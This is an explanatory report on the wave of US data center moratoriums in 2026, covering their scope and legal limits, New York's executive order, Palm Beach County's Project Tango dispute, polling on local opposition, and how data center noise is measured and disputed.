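# Noise, water, power and electricity prices: the grievances behind the August 2026 data center moratoriums, and the evidence for them

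## What are these data centers, and what is a moratorium?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the power supplies, network links and cooling machinery that keep them running. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, describes data centers as the backbone of the internet. Email, bank records, streamed video and AI chatbots all depend on them. Deseret News (2026) reported in May that about 3,000 data centers were operating in the United States and some 700 more were under construction.

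For decades, few people outside the industry gave data centers much thought, until AI companies and their suppliers began to propose far larger ones. By August 2026, hundreds of towns, cities and counties had halted new data centers or taken formal steps to do so, usually through a moratorium, which is a temporary stop on accepting or approving applications. A few places have passed permanent bans.

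### From the grid to the outside air

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines, often through a substation that serves only that customer. Transformers lower the voltage, and the current then passes through banks of batteries, which cover the first moments of any interruption, to racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. The chips in those servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. The data leaving over the fiber lines carries almost no energy, so a site whose servers draw 50 megawatts must remove about 50 megawatts of heat, day and night, or the chips will overheat within minutes.

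Cooling equipment moves that heat outdoors in stages. Fans blow cool air through the servers, or pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. The warmed air or liquid transfers its heat to a loop of water, and in many designs a chiller, essentially a large refrigerator, cools that loop. To release the heat outdoors, some sites blow air over coils, as a car radiator does, while others let water evaporate in a cooling tower, which saves electricity but uses up the water. Most of a data center's steady noise comes from the fans and chillers, and at sites with cooling towers, most of the water goes to evaporation. The cooling equipment and losses in the electrical equipment typically add somewhere between a tenth and a half to the power the servers draw.

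When the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes at most while diesel generators start up to cover longer outages. Operators also test the generators regularly, so even a site that never loses power burns some fuel. A large site needs many generators. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) describes a proposal near Massena, in northern New York, with 316 diesel generators for a projected demand of 635 megawatts, or about one for every two megawatts.

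A megawatt measures the rate of electricity use, as miles per hour measures the rate of travel. Using one megawatt continuously for a year consumes 8,760 megawatt-hours. The average American home uses about 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, so that would supply roughly 800 homes. At full load, a 50-megawatt data center would use as much electricity as about 40,000 homes, and the Massena proposal as much as about half a million. These figures are upper limits because few sites run at their full rating all year. A data center's demand is also much steadier than a home's, which may be several times its average on a hot evening and very low at four in the morning.

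The new AI sites differ from earlier data centers mainly in size. Kline Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues (2026) trace the growth in *Key Considerations for Data Center Development*, a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Data centers went from server closets in offices and universities to purpose-built halls, and then to the "hyperscale" campuses that began with cloud computing and have spread faster with AI. According to the report, data centers in the early internet years rarely used enough power to strain local resources, and rarely drew scrutiny. Each rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe, can also draw far more power than before. An ordinary rack draws perhaps 5 to 15 kilowatts, while one packed with AI chips can draw more than 100, the steady use of about 80 homes. At that density, air alone can't keep the chips cool.

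There is no agreed threshold for calling a data center "hyperscale." The Rockefeller Institute uses a minimum of 5,000 servers, while laws tend to use megawatts. Developers also have reasons to avoid the word. The company behind a proposed 180-megawatt project in Albany calls it an "edge" data center, a term for facilities that serve nearby customers. The law firm Cuddy & Feder estimates in *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that a 50-megawatt facility typically covers at least 150,000 square feet. The smallest of the three buildings planned near Massena would cover about 400,000 square feet, twice the size of the nearest Walmart.

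Metropolitan areas have long hosted the data centers behind cloud services, but two-thirds of new facilities are headed for rural communities, according to *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026). Many of the local governments now deciding on these projects have never handled one.

### What a local moratorium does

A moratorium typically pauses applications while a local government studies the effects of data centers and writes rules for them. On June 8, 2026, for example, the city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, voted for a 150-day pause. According to the City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026), a task force would hold seven meetings during the pause and recommend policy changes, which the council could act on near the end date of November 5. Some pauses end on schedule. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium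 2026 Tracker*, an analysis for GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings, reports that Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse once it had passed data center regulations.

Towns, cities and counties can all pass moratoriums, but only with the powers their state gives them, which vary considerably. California law lets a city adopt an urgency moratorium for 45 days and then extend it to roughly two years. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning authority. Hill County nonetheless became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, and a developer sued for $100 million. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), the commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Even a county that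 has the power to pass a moratorium may have to justify using it. The developer of what would be California's largest data center has challenged Imperial County's emergency moratorium, arguing that state law requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that opposition from residents is not one.

Most pauses run from 6 to 18 months, according to Adhikari, and 12 months is the most common first term. Some fall well outside that range. Commerce, California, chose 45 days, and Huron County, Michigan, approved three years, according to the Kiowa County Press article *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows*. Adhikari found 25 jurisdictions that had extended a moratorium in 2026, and argues that a pause is drifting toward prohibition if it keeps getting renewed while the promised study remains unfinished. In June 2026, more than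 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent citywide ban, which only another public vote can undo.

Some moratoriums cover every new data center and others only large ones. Montgomery County, Maryland, set a 25-megawatt threshold for the 18-month pause that S&P Global (2026) reported in early August. The threshold applies to the combined demand of "a facility or group of facilities," which presumably keeps developers from splitting one campus into several small applications. Thresholds in bills for statewide pauses vary widely. Among the bills that the Rockefeller Institute listed in June, Virginia's would have covered data centers of 1 megawatt or more, South Carolina's 5 or more, and South Dakota's 50 or more, while bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin set the threshold at 100.

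Moratoriums usually don't stop projects that already have their approvals, partly for legal reasons. In many states, a landowner who holds a valid permit and has spent money relying on it gains a "vested right" to build under the old rules. ECO TIP West is making this argument against Chatham County, North Carolina. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the use was allowed by right. Many councils avoid this dispute by exempting such projects from the start. Charlotte's pause doesn't apply to existing projects, and Tulsa, Oklahoma, let major projects already in its pipeline go ahead.

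Pending applications have weaker protection, and local practice varies. Montgomery County's moratorium applies to any project without a building permit, so a developer could be well into the process and still have to wait. In Clay County, Florida, the planning commission confirmed that it could not approve pending applications while the moratorium was in effect.

The moratoriums seem to have had little net effect on construction so far. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported on a project-by-project review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The review found that only about 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts of data centers planned in places with moratoriums were likely to be delayed. The moratoriums generally didn't cover the other projects' sites or permits, or didn't overlap with their timelines. The review excluded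 a separate pause in Texas. It was also a forecast for projects already planned, so it doesn't include projects that developers never proposed because of local opposition.

### Why the counts run from 54 to 632

No public agency keeps a register of local moratoriums. Every national total comes from someone's own search through news reports, ordinances or meeting minutes, and the searchers looked for different things. *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes a tracker released in August by the National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) summarizes a tally that the technology news site The Information had published by the end of June. Tilton used a dataset from FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps energy and data center projects.

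| Who counted | When (2026) | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center (Kline Tyndall and colleagues) | July | 54 | Local moratoriums enacted |
| National League of Cities (Route Fifty) | August | At least 76 | Attempts at a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successful |
| The Information (Chang) | June | Over 300 | Temporary and permanent bans and moratoriums since 2023 |
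| GatherGov (Adhikari) | September | 632 | Places that took any formal step since January, from ordering a staff study to extending a pause |
| FracTracker Alliance (Tilton) | August | Nearly 700 | Local policies that restrict data centers, zoning updates included, whether proposed or enacted |

The two lowest figures are surely too low as national totals. Route Fifty cites a separate Georgia Tech tracker showing almost 40 local governments with moratoriums in Georgia alone, and Kiowa County Press counted roughly 20 in Michigan. Those two states alone would reach the Bipartisan Policy Center's national total of 54. The League says its list is incomplete. For instance, its three permanent bans don't include the one in San Marcos, Texas, which made data centers ineligible in every zoning district in June.

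GatherGov's headline, by contrast, overstates the count. It says 632 places hit "pause," but fewer than half had adopted or extended a moratorium. 270 jurisdictions had adopted one and 25 had extended one. Another 120 had formally introduced an ordinance or held a first reading, and 232 had only asked staff or lawyers to look into it. These categories add up to 647, which suggests that some places appear twice. GatherGov also used an AI model to sort the meeting records into stages, and it sells the monitoring service that the article promotes. FracTracker's total is broader still. It reports that 84% of its policies are in force, but a zoning update may well allow data centers under conditions rather than keep them out.

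The most useful counts of adopted pauses and bans are The Information's 300-plus and GatherGov's 295. They agree less closely than they seem to, because one covers 2023 to June 2026 and the other covers January to early September 2026. Around 300 is still a fair working figure for the summer, though possibly a low one. By October 7, Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) put the number of places with a moratorium or ban close to 500. In April, a tracker cited by Deseret News had counted only 69 jurisdictions with active moratoriums. Some of that growth must reflect better searching, but the rise is real. GatherGov found the phrase "data center moratorium" almost nowhere in local meetings in mid-2025, and more than 800 times a month by the following summer.

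### New York's order

On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers. It applies to facilities that would draw 50 megawatts or more and can last up to one year. The order works only by pausing the environmental permits that a big project needs from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation. Cuddy & Feder note that the pause also covers pending applications that the department has not yet deemed complete. In the meantime, the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, is to review the general effects of data centers on energy demand, water and air, and the state is to draw up a framework for what developers should offer the communities that host them.

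The legislature had passed a stronger bill on June 4, with a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, a separate class of electricity customer for large data centers, and energy efficiency goals. Hochul issued the narrower order instead of signing it. WilmerHale sees this as a possible sign of doubt about whether the concerns were well founded or how best to address them. The order's higher threshold matters mostly for mid-sized sites. The five New York proposals that the Rockefeller Institute described in June range from 180 to 635 megawatts, well above both thresholds.

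According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting to connect to the state's grid as of May, more than 8 gigawatts of which joined the queue in 2025. If developers built all of these data centers and ran them constantly at full capacity, which is unlikely, they would use as much electricity as nearly ten million average American homes.

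Other governors held back, but local governments went ahead, and some of their residents began to cite New York at meetings as far away as Ottawa, Kansas. Hillsboro, a technology hub outside Portland, approved Oregon's first moratorium on July 27. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 5 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

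## What did residents and officials object to in August 2026?

Residents of Dowagiac, Michigan, complained of a constant hum from the cooling fans of a huge AI data center. One of them, Lindy Valenzuela, said a few minutes outdoors was enough to bring on a headache. WPTV, a television station in West Palm Beach, Florida, reported their complaints on August 4, shortly before the state's primary elections. The station looked outside Florida for an example because, it reported, none of the state's more than 100 data centers is hyperscale.

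WPTV gave no sound measurements from Dowagiac, and the noise there may not predict well how loud another site with different equipment would be. But Floridians had no closer example. Mehran Basiratmand of Florida Atlantic University, who once chaired the policy board of the state's largest data center, told the station that people's concerns about noise, water and electricity were legitimate.

### Project Tango

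Much of the argument in South Florida was about one proposal, code-named Project Tango. The site covers 202 acres of western Palm Beach County, between a gas-fired power plant and Arden, a development of 2,300 homes. An elementary school stands roughly 900 to 1,200 feet away. The data center's projected demand was 600 megawatts. At full load, it would use as much electricity as about half a million average American homes.

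The county first approved the site in 2016, under a land-use category meant to bring in jobs, and the owner, PBA Holdings, seemed to be planning a warehouse park. In 2021 PBA agreed to sell 135 acres of the site to a warehouse developer, WPB Logistics, according to Stet News' *County denial could bolster behind-scenes case against AI data center* (2026). The approved plans allowed 1.2 million square feet of warehouses and only about 206,000 square feet of data center. Stet News' *Massive data storage facility on fast track* (2025) describes how the county's Business Development Board then brought the owners a possible tenant. In October 2025, PBA applied to build almost 1.8 million square feet of data center.

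Residents learned of the plan in early December, when two key votes were less than a week apart, and their protests helped force a postponement. After a raucous town hall meeting in February, PBA cut the data center to about 1.03 million square feet and added warehouse space. *Project Tango*, the Palm Beach County zoning division's public record of the case, lists the whole revised project at nearly 3.6 million square feet, up from the 2.02 million the county had already approved.

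Neighbors still objected to the smaller version. Ben Brown, vice president of Arden's homeowners' association, told WPTV that residents worried about heat from the site, water for cooling and low-frequency noise, and that a project of that size did not belong beside a school. A petition quoted in Boca Post's *Loxahatchee Area Residents Push Back On Massive 'Project Tango' Data Center Plan* had drawn 1,163 signatures, and its organizers also warned of pollution and higher utility costs. WLRN (2026), a South Florida public radio station, reported that more than 100 people packed the hearing room on July 2. The county's Zoning Commission, which advises the elected commissioners, voted 6-0 that day to recommend denial.

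Ernie Cox, the project's manager, told WPTV that it would bring 1,700 jobs during five years of construction, 500 to 600 permanent jobs, and a large financial benefit to the county. PBA agreed to more than a dozen conditions, including noise studies and a closed-loop cooling system. The county's planning staff recommended approval with those conditions.

The county commissioners rejected the project anyway, 5-1, on July 15 after a hearing of nearly 12 hours. Sheriff's deputies removed four people from the room, one of them for applauding. Commissioner Maria Marino, who cast the only vote in favor, said the county needed the project and pointed out that it would replace an asphalt plant and a concrete plant already on the land.

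The commissioners' reasons were narrower than the residents'. The hearing was quasi-judicial, so commissioners had to act somewhat like judges, applying the county's rules to the evidence in front of them. Mayor Sara Baxter, whose district includes the site, could not vote because she had already opposed the project in public. Tatiana Yaques, a retired land-use attorney, told commissioners at the hearing to consider whether the project fit the county's comprehensive plan, its master document for growth. They did, and Vice Mayor Marci Woodward concluded that the project was incompatible with the plan and needed too many special conditions, according to WLRN's *'Not compatible': Palm Beach County rejects controversial Project Tango AI data center* (2026). Commissioner Maria Sachs objected that none of the developer's experts could compare the project with Florida's existing data centers. Neither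 commissioner's objection depended on how loud the site would be or how much water it would use.

The denial applied only to the extra square footage, so PBA and WPB Logistics kept the right to build 2.02 million square feet. They could also ask county staff to let them convert their approved warehouses to data centers without a public hearing. Stet News calculated that such conversions could produce about 2 million square feet of data center space, nearly twice what the commissioners had rejected.

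On October 7, county staff let PBA expand its data center space from 200,000 to nearly 700,000 square feet (Engelhardt, 2026, *Project Tango grows*), about two-thirds of what the commissioners had voted down in July. Nine days before the approval, PBA's lawyer had sent the county a letter threatening to sue and warning the zoning director that she could be personally liable. The letter became public in November (Engelhardt, 2026, *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*). In it, the lawyer objected to the staff's requests for studies of noise, vibration and heat, arguing that the county's code gave staff no power to demand them for a change within a plan the county had already approved. PBA had accepted noise studies in July as a condition of the larger project. The zoning director signed the approval but attached many conditions, some of which PBA rejects. By late November, a repeat of the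 public hearing was approaching.

### Palm Beach County's one-year pause

In early July, a week before the Project Tango vote, county commissioners voted 5-2 to freeze new data center applications while staff drafted a moratorium. Baxter said that hundreds of emails from residents had prompted the move. The commissioners approved the moratorium 7-0 on first reading on August 27 and adopted it unanimously on September 24 (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). It doesn't cover Project Tango, because the owners applied before the freeze.

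Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) contains the draft text of the moratorium and the official reasons for it. The moratorium applies to any single location with an expected peak demand of 50 megawatts or more, averaged over the busiest 15 minutes of the month. If several companies share a site, their demand is combined. The moratorium ends after a year or when new rules take effect, whichever comes first. It also covers pending applications, unless the county had already deemed them complete enough to review.

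The main reason in the staff's analysis is that the county's land development code "does not adequately regulate" data centers. Staff also wrote that they had "already identified significant impacts" from noise, water and power consumption, water disposal and incompatibility with neighboring uses. Their report contains no measurements or studies to support this, and the draft text doesn't mention any harm from data centers. Staff wrote that they would use the pause to gather more research, and that the resulting rules might require sound studies, wider buffers and coordination with utilities.

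At the August hearing, commissioners went further than the staff had. They discussed capping a data center's demand at 50 megawatts, limiting its water use, noise and heat, and setting up a permanent task force, according to WPTV. They also wanted developers to commit to dismantling the buildings and cleaning up the land if a data center closed or went bankrupt.

Palm Beach County staff listed ten other Florida counties that had already adopted moratoriums, seven of them for one year. Bay County chose six months, Leon County chose 18, and Miami-Dade's lasts until the county passes permanent rules. Five of the ten set no megawatt threshold. Pasco County, near Tampa, set one at 2.5 megawatts, low enough to cover many ordinary data centers. Pasco's commissioners had received many emails before they acted, and Axios' *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) lists water use,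 pollution and noise as the concerns around Tampa Bay.

### What other governments decided, and why

Outside Florida, governments that acted around the same time chose quite different terms.

| Place | Decision (2026) | Length and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach County, Florida | Adopted unanimously on September 24 | Up to one year, for sites of 50 megawatts or more |
| Durham County, North Carolina | Adopted 4-1 on August 24 | Nine months, for data centers over 100,000 square feet |
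| Montgomery County, Maryland | Council lengthened a six-month pause, by early August | 18 months |
| Frederick County, Maryland | County executive's order of July 1 | Until the end of the year, for new permits and approvals |
| Harford County, Maryland | Ban passed in June | Permanent, for all data centers |
| Fort Worth, Texas | Unanimous first step on August 11 | 90 days from February 2027, if the council approves |

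In Durham County, many of the residents who spoke wanted a pause with no exceptions. *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers* (Platt, 2026) reports that Emily Sutton, a farmer who had struggled through a drought, told the commissioners she needed water to grow food and didn't want to compete with data centers for land. The county explains the pause more tentatively, saying that large data centers "can" require significant electricity and water and "may" affect infrastructure and surrounding communities, so staff need time to study the issues and amend the development rules.

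The commissioners exempted anything smaller than 100,000 square feet. Floor area is a rough measure of a data center, though, because a building full of AI racks can draw far more power than an ordinary one of the same size.

Montgomery County's 18-month moratorium was a compromise between proposals for six months and two years. Nachman (2026), in *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban*, quotes two of the sponsors. Evan Glass wanted the county to have time to "get this right," so that economic gains didn't come at the expense of the environment and residents' needs. Will Jawando, who had wanted the longer pause, argued that a mistake would be permanent because nobody can undo a data center once it's built. Both arguments are about the risk of deciding too early, so they hold even if most of the feared harms turn out to be small, as long as the county can't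 yet tell how large they will be.

Residents' and officials' reasons differed most clearly in Harford County. In April, Bryan Cornell heard a rumor that a developer was considering the golf course behind his house. He and a neighbor, Krissy Flatau, started a group to fight data centers in the county. Flatau feared that her children and grandchildren would stop visiting if there were an industrial site across the street. The county executive, Bob Cassilly, who proposed the ban, based his case almost entirely on electricity. He said that the county had already studied the matter and didn't have enough electrical capacity for hyperscale data centers, and that allowing them would raise energy prices for residents who were already struggling. He saw no point in a moratorium because he considered the question settled.

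Most of the other governments had no such answer. They usually wrote that their rules predated these facilities and that they needed time to learn more. A moratorium passed for those reasons is weak evidence that data centers do harm, because a council can pass one without deciding whether they do. *Data center moratorium takes first steps* (Lopez, 2026) reported that the Fort Worth council took its first step toward a moratorium on the same day it voted on an advisory committee on data centers.

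### What the polls found

Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the climate news site Heatmap, asked registered voters whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. Of the 2,045 who answered between August 8 and 13, 2026, 75% were opposed and more than 60% were strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*. The polling firm texted them a link to a web survey, and the margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. In August 2025, the same question had split voters almost evenly, with 43% in support and 42% opposed. The wording didn't change, so it doesn't explain the 33-point rise in opposition. Opponents now outnumber supporters by 43 points among Republicans and 75 points among Democrats.

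Other pollsters found lower opposition, but still a clear majority. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from mid-June to mid-July and found that 61% opposed a data center near their home, up 12 points in four months. A Decision Desk poll cited by TechRadar (2026) found 69% opposed. Differences in wording and sample presumably explain some of the gap, since Heatmap polled only registered voters. Opinion was also changing fast enough that polls taken a month apart could differ. A range of 60% to 75% is a fairer summary than any single figure.

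Dislike of AI probably helps explain why opposition to local data centers is high, but not why it rose so quickly. In the Annenberg results, opposition jumped while the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed at 39%. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, surveyed 2,007 adults with the firm Public First in August. Most supported building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was training AI models.

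Electricity prices are a more likely explanation for the rise. In May, Heatmap Pro asked 4,118 registered voters whether they blamed each of about a dozen possible causes for rising power costs "a lot," "a little" or "not at all." Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* reports that more than half blamed new data centers a lot, up from 28% the previous August, which moved data centers from near the bottom of the list to the top. Blame was highest among voters aged 18 to 34, at 67%, and lowest among those over 65, at 44%. Because voters were only rating causes the pollster had supplied, their answers are not evidence of what raised their bills. Heatmap noted that prices were climbing before the AI boom began.

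*Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 people that YouGov conducted in March for the California Institute of Technology. Asked for their biggest environmental concern about data centers, 45% of respondents named electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and only 5% noise.

The same survey also suggests that, as of March, many people hadn't thought very hard about data centers, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these numbers. When the researchers asked about a national ban, the most common answer was "not sure," at 45%. They then asked the people who hadn't backed a national ban about state and county bans, and total support for some kind of ban reached 52%. But about one respondent in ten supported a ban and also supported a data center in their own county, which the ban would have prevented.

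### Why noise comes up at hearings but not in polls

Distance is the simplest explanation for why only 5% of Americans put noise first, while WPTV called it a primary concern of Project Tango's opponents and Palm Beach County's staff listed it before water and power. A fan bothers only people who can hear it, while a rise in electricity rates affects everyone the utility serves. Fortune (2026) reported that 8% of Americans say they know for sure that they live near a data center, and another 15% think they might. By the Pew Research Center's count, 38% live within five miles of one, so many people evidently haven't noticed the data center in their area, and five miles is well out of earshot.

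A national sample will therefore include very few people who live next to a noisy data center, even if all of them are miserable. By contrast, the people who take a day off work to attend a zoning hearing on a particular site tend to be those who would live closest to it.

Clark and colleagues also let each respondent pick only one concern, from a list of environmental ones. Someone who worried about the power supply first and noise second would count only toward electricity. The 5% is therefore the share of respondents who ranked noise above everything else on the list, a much stricter test than being bothered by it.

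A Florida county commission can decide whether a loud industrial building belongs next to a school, but it can't change the rates of the state's big private utilities, which state regulators set. So residents who want to win a zoning case have good reason to talk about noise even if their power bill worries them more. At the Project Tango hearing, they could also attack the developer's sound study, which an independent reviewer had called badly incomplete.

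Noise wasn't the main objection everywhere. In Durham, Sutton spoke about water and land, and in Harford County, Cassilly spoke about power. In Putnam County, in northeastern Florida, an official asked for a committee to study the effects of data centers on the water supply, the power grid, roads and the tax base, according to Putnam County (2026). Noise seems to be the main objection mostly where a project has a known address with homes beside it.

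### What supporters said

Developers and their allies mostly pointed to money and jobs, though some also argued that the fears were wrong. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, said that many concerns about data centers were "misunderstood or vastly overstated," and that hasty rules could make the state miss a generational economic opportunity. Brad Young, a member of the Frederick County Council, thought his county's pause was unnecessary because the county had already gathered public comment and agreed on rules. He wanted to confine data centers to one area, regulate them strictly and tax them heavily, so that homeowners would pay less.

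Some towns do want data centers. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium this year, but the governor vetoed it because it had no exception for a data center planned at a closed mill in Jay. The town had struggled to find another use for the mill and had already approved the project.

The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, tested which arguments for data centers voters find persuasive. Arguments about taxes and jobs did better than those about competition with China. The two most persuasive were that data centers pay taxes that lower their neighbors' property taxes, and that new data centers "bring their own power" and recycle their water. Many data centers don't keep the second promise, since they draw their electricity from the grid. Still, its popularity suggests that much of the opposition is conditional. People who object to paying for a data center through their power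 bills might accept one that demonstrably cost them nothing.

### Not knowing who is coming

Such promises are hard to believe when they come from an unnamed company. Project Tango got its code name because Florida law, to help the state compete for investment, lets a prospective business keep its identity out of public records for up to a year. The county knew who owned the land and who had filed the application, but not who would use the data center.

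The secrecy irritated commissioners as well as residents. "I think it's important who owns the damn thing," Sachs said at the August 27 hearing (Brutus, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data*). Commissioners asked about requiring disclosure, but staff warned that a local rule might conflict with the state's confidentiality law. The Putnam County official wanted to bar the county from signing nondisclosure agreements at all.

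Besides causing bad feeling, the secrecy makes developers' estimates hard to check. A tenant's choice of servers and cooling equipment affects how much noise a site makes and how much water and power it needs. If nobody will name the tenant, residents have little way to compare the developer's estimates with the tenant's record elsewhere. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that estimates of the effects of data centers vary greatly, partly because companies keep the data on their construction and operations private. Without good public information, people's worries tend to grow and mix with a more general distrust of large technology companies. Brookings concludes that a pause will achieve little unless governments use it to get that information from the companies.

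In September, Palm Beach County's staff asked PBA Holdings for Project Tango's capacity in megawatts and for confirmation that the eventual user wasn't a foreign entity. PBA's lawyer included both in a list of requests that he said the county had no authority to make.

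## How loud is a data center for its neighbors?

Near homes, the few published readings of noise from operating data centers range from the 50s to the low 60s in decibels, about as loud as a conversation. That's too quiet to damage hearing, but it can disturb sleep when it lasts all night, and a low hum can be more intrusive than other noise with the same standard reading. Most of the readings come from people with a stake in the result, so it's hard to say how typical they are.

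### What makes the noise

Most of the constant noise comes from cooling. Ramboll's *Preliminary Sound Modeling Report* (2023), for a three-story data center proposed in Fairfax County, Virginia, lists rooftop exhaust fans, indoor air handlers and emergency generators as the main sources. Many sites also have outdoor chillers or cooling towers, which the engineering firm Salas O'Brien counts among the loudest continuous sources on a data center campus. The firm notes that sound from inside a chiller escapes through its exhaust opening. Large transformers add a steady hum.

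Backup generators are usually louder, but they seldom run. Palm Beach County's rules let them reach 75 decibels at a neighbor's property, compared with 60 for fans and other fixed machinery. They can be tested once a week for up to 30 minutes, during the day and not on Sundays. If that limit applies to each generator separately, a site with hundreds of them could still be testing for much of the week.

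Some new sites generate their own electricity, which makes engine noise a constant problem rather than an occasional one. The data center being built in Vineland, New Jersey, is planned to generate 85% of its power from natural gas, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount*.

### How decibels add up and fade

The decibel scale is logarithmic. Each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Doubling the energy adds only 3 dB, so two fans that each produce 50 dB at a neighbor's window produce 53 dB together, not 100. At the same distance, n identical sources are 10 × log10(n) dB louder than one, so ten fans are 10 dB louder and a hundred are 20 dB louder. A much quieter source adds almost nothing, so a 40 dB fan and a 50 dB fan together still produce about 50 dB.

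Sound from a small source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. A machine that measures 60 dB at 500 feet would measure about 54 at 1,000 feet and 48 at 2,000. Close to a large source, such as a long row of fans, the level falls more slowly, and the 6 dB rule starts to apply only at distances greater than the row's length. On a calm night, a layer of warm air above cooler air can bend sound back toward the ground and carry it much farther than usual.

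Most noise rules use dBA, a scale that adjusts readings to match how sensitive the ear is to different pitches. The adjustment takes about 26 dB off a deep hum at 63 hertz (cycles per second) and nothing off a tone at 1,000 hertz. The dBC scale takes less than 1 dB off the same hum. The equipment ratings in Jacobs' *Project Tango Data Center Preliminary Sound Impact Assessment* (2026), the developer's sound study, show how far apart the two scales can be. One bay of cooling fans has a rating of 88 dBA. Converting the same figures to dBC gives about 99. (These ratings describe the fans' total output, not what someone standing nearby would hear.)

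The dBA adjustment discounts low pitches because people hear them less well. But air, walls and closed windows block high-pitched sound much better than low-pitched sound, so the noise that reaches a bedroom may be mostly hum. A site can therefore comply with a dBA limit while people indoors hear a drone that barely raises the dBA reading.

### The dispute over Project Tango's sound study

Jacobs, an engineering firm working for the developer, PBA Holdings, predicted noise levels of 45 dBA at the home nearest the Project Tango data center. Santiago Lattanzio, an independent reviewer, called the developer's noise claims wildly inaccurate. According to WLRN, he said the acoustic model covered only five fans and five chillers, but cooling the site would take about 180 modules spread over two and a half football fields.

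If Lattanzio was right, the error could be large. Suppose the model contained ten equally loud machines and the finished site had 180, all at the same distance from the nearest home. The true level would exceed the prediction by 10 × log10(180/10), or about 12.6 dB. The home would get about 58 dBA instead of the predicted 45, which most people would hear as more than twice as loud.

But Jacobs doesn't seem to have left out that much equipment. The April study's text mentions one dry cooler (a bank of fans that cools liquid by blowing air over coils) and one chiller for each of five buildings, which is probably where Lattanzio's count came from. The table of equipment in the model, however, lists 36 fan bays for each of the three smaller buildings and 54 for each of the two larger ones, a total of 216, which is more than the 180 Lattanzio called for. Jacobs supplemented the study in June,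 so the criticism may refer to a different version.

Even a model with only five fan bays would have been wrong by much less than 12.6 dB, because the chillers and transformers are much louder than individual fan bays. By Jacobs' ratings in dBA, one chiller gives off about 30 times as much sound as one fan bay, and each of the site's four transformers is nearly as loud as a chiller. If all the equipment were the same distance away, removing 211 of the 216 fan bays would lower the total by only about 2.5 dBA. The dBC total would fall by about 5.5, because the fans make most of the low-frequency sound.

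Lattanzio also complained that PBA had not guaranteed which equipment it would use, explained its modeling openly or given clear plans for soundproofing. These complaints are better supported. Jacobs describes its equipment data as "representative" and leaves the detailed specifications for later. Its assumption of one chiller per building is especially weak. A large air-cooled chiller typically removes one or two megawatts of heat, and the smallest buildings would each hold 100 megawatts of servers, so the dry coolers would have to remove nearly all the heat, even in a Florida summer. If the unnamed tenant wanted ten chillers per building, the total noise at the nearest home would rise by about 6 dB, to roughly 51 dBA. The model also leaves out the backup generators.

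John Eubanks, the lawyer for Arden's residents, argued that Jacobs had given no methodology to support its conclusion, according to Stet News' *Zoning Board denies Project Tango AI data center* (2026). That seems unfair, because the April study names its software and the international standard behind its calculations. It also assumes that the wind blows from every machine toward the listener at once, which is physically impossible but tends to overestimate the noise.

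Jacobs pointed out that 45 dBA is within the range of existing noise near the homes, but that range is wide. At one monitor near Arden in January, the hourly average fell to 39 dBA in the early hours of one morning. The next night it stayed above 50 dBA, possibly because the neighboring power plant had started more turbines. A steady 45 dBA would probably be easy to hear on the quieter night and hard to pick out on the louder one.

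PBA said the low-frequency hum would stay below 60 to 65 dBC, which it gave as the threshold for disturbing sleep. The April study reports only dBA, but its equipment ratings allow a rough check. The site's total noise output is about 9 dB higher in dBC than in dBA, and air absorbs low frequencies least, so 45 dBA at the nearest home would correspond to at least 54 dBC. That is consistent with PBA's claim if the equipment list is right.

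PBA also promised to place louder equipment farther from the neighbors, move cooling systems indoors, and use 216,000 square feet of utility buildings as a sound buffer. Jacobs proposed barriers beside the transformers. According to Stet News, PBA offered to reimburse the county for hiring an expert to review its noise studies.

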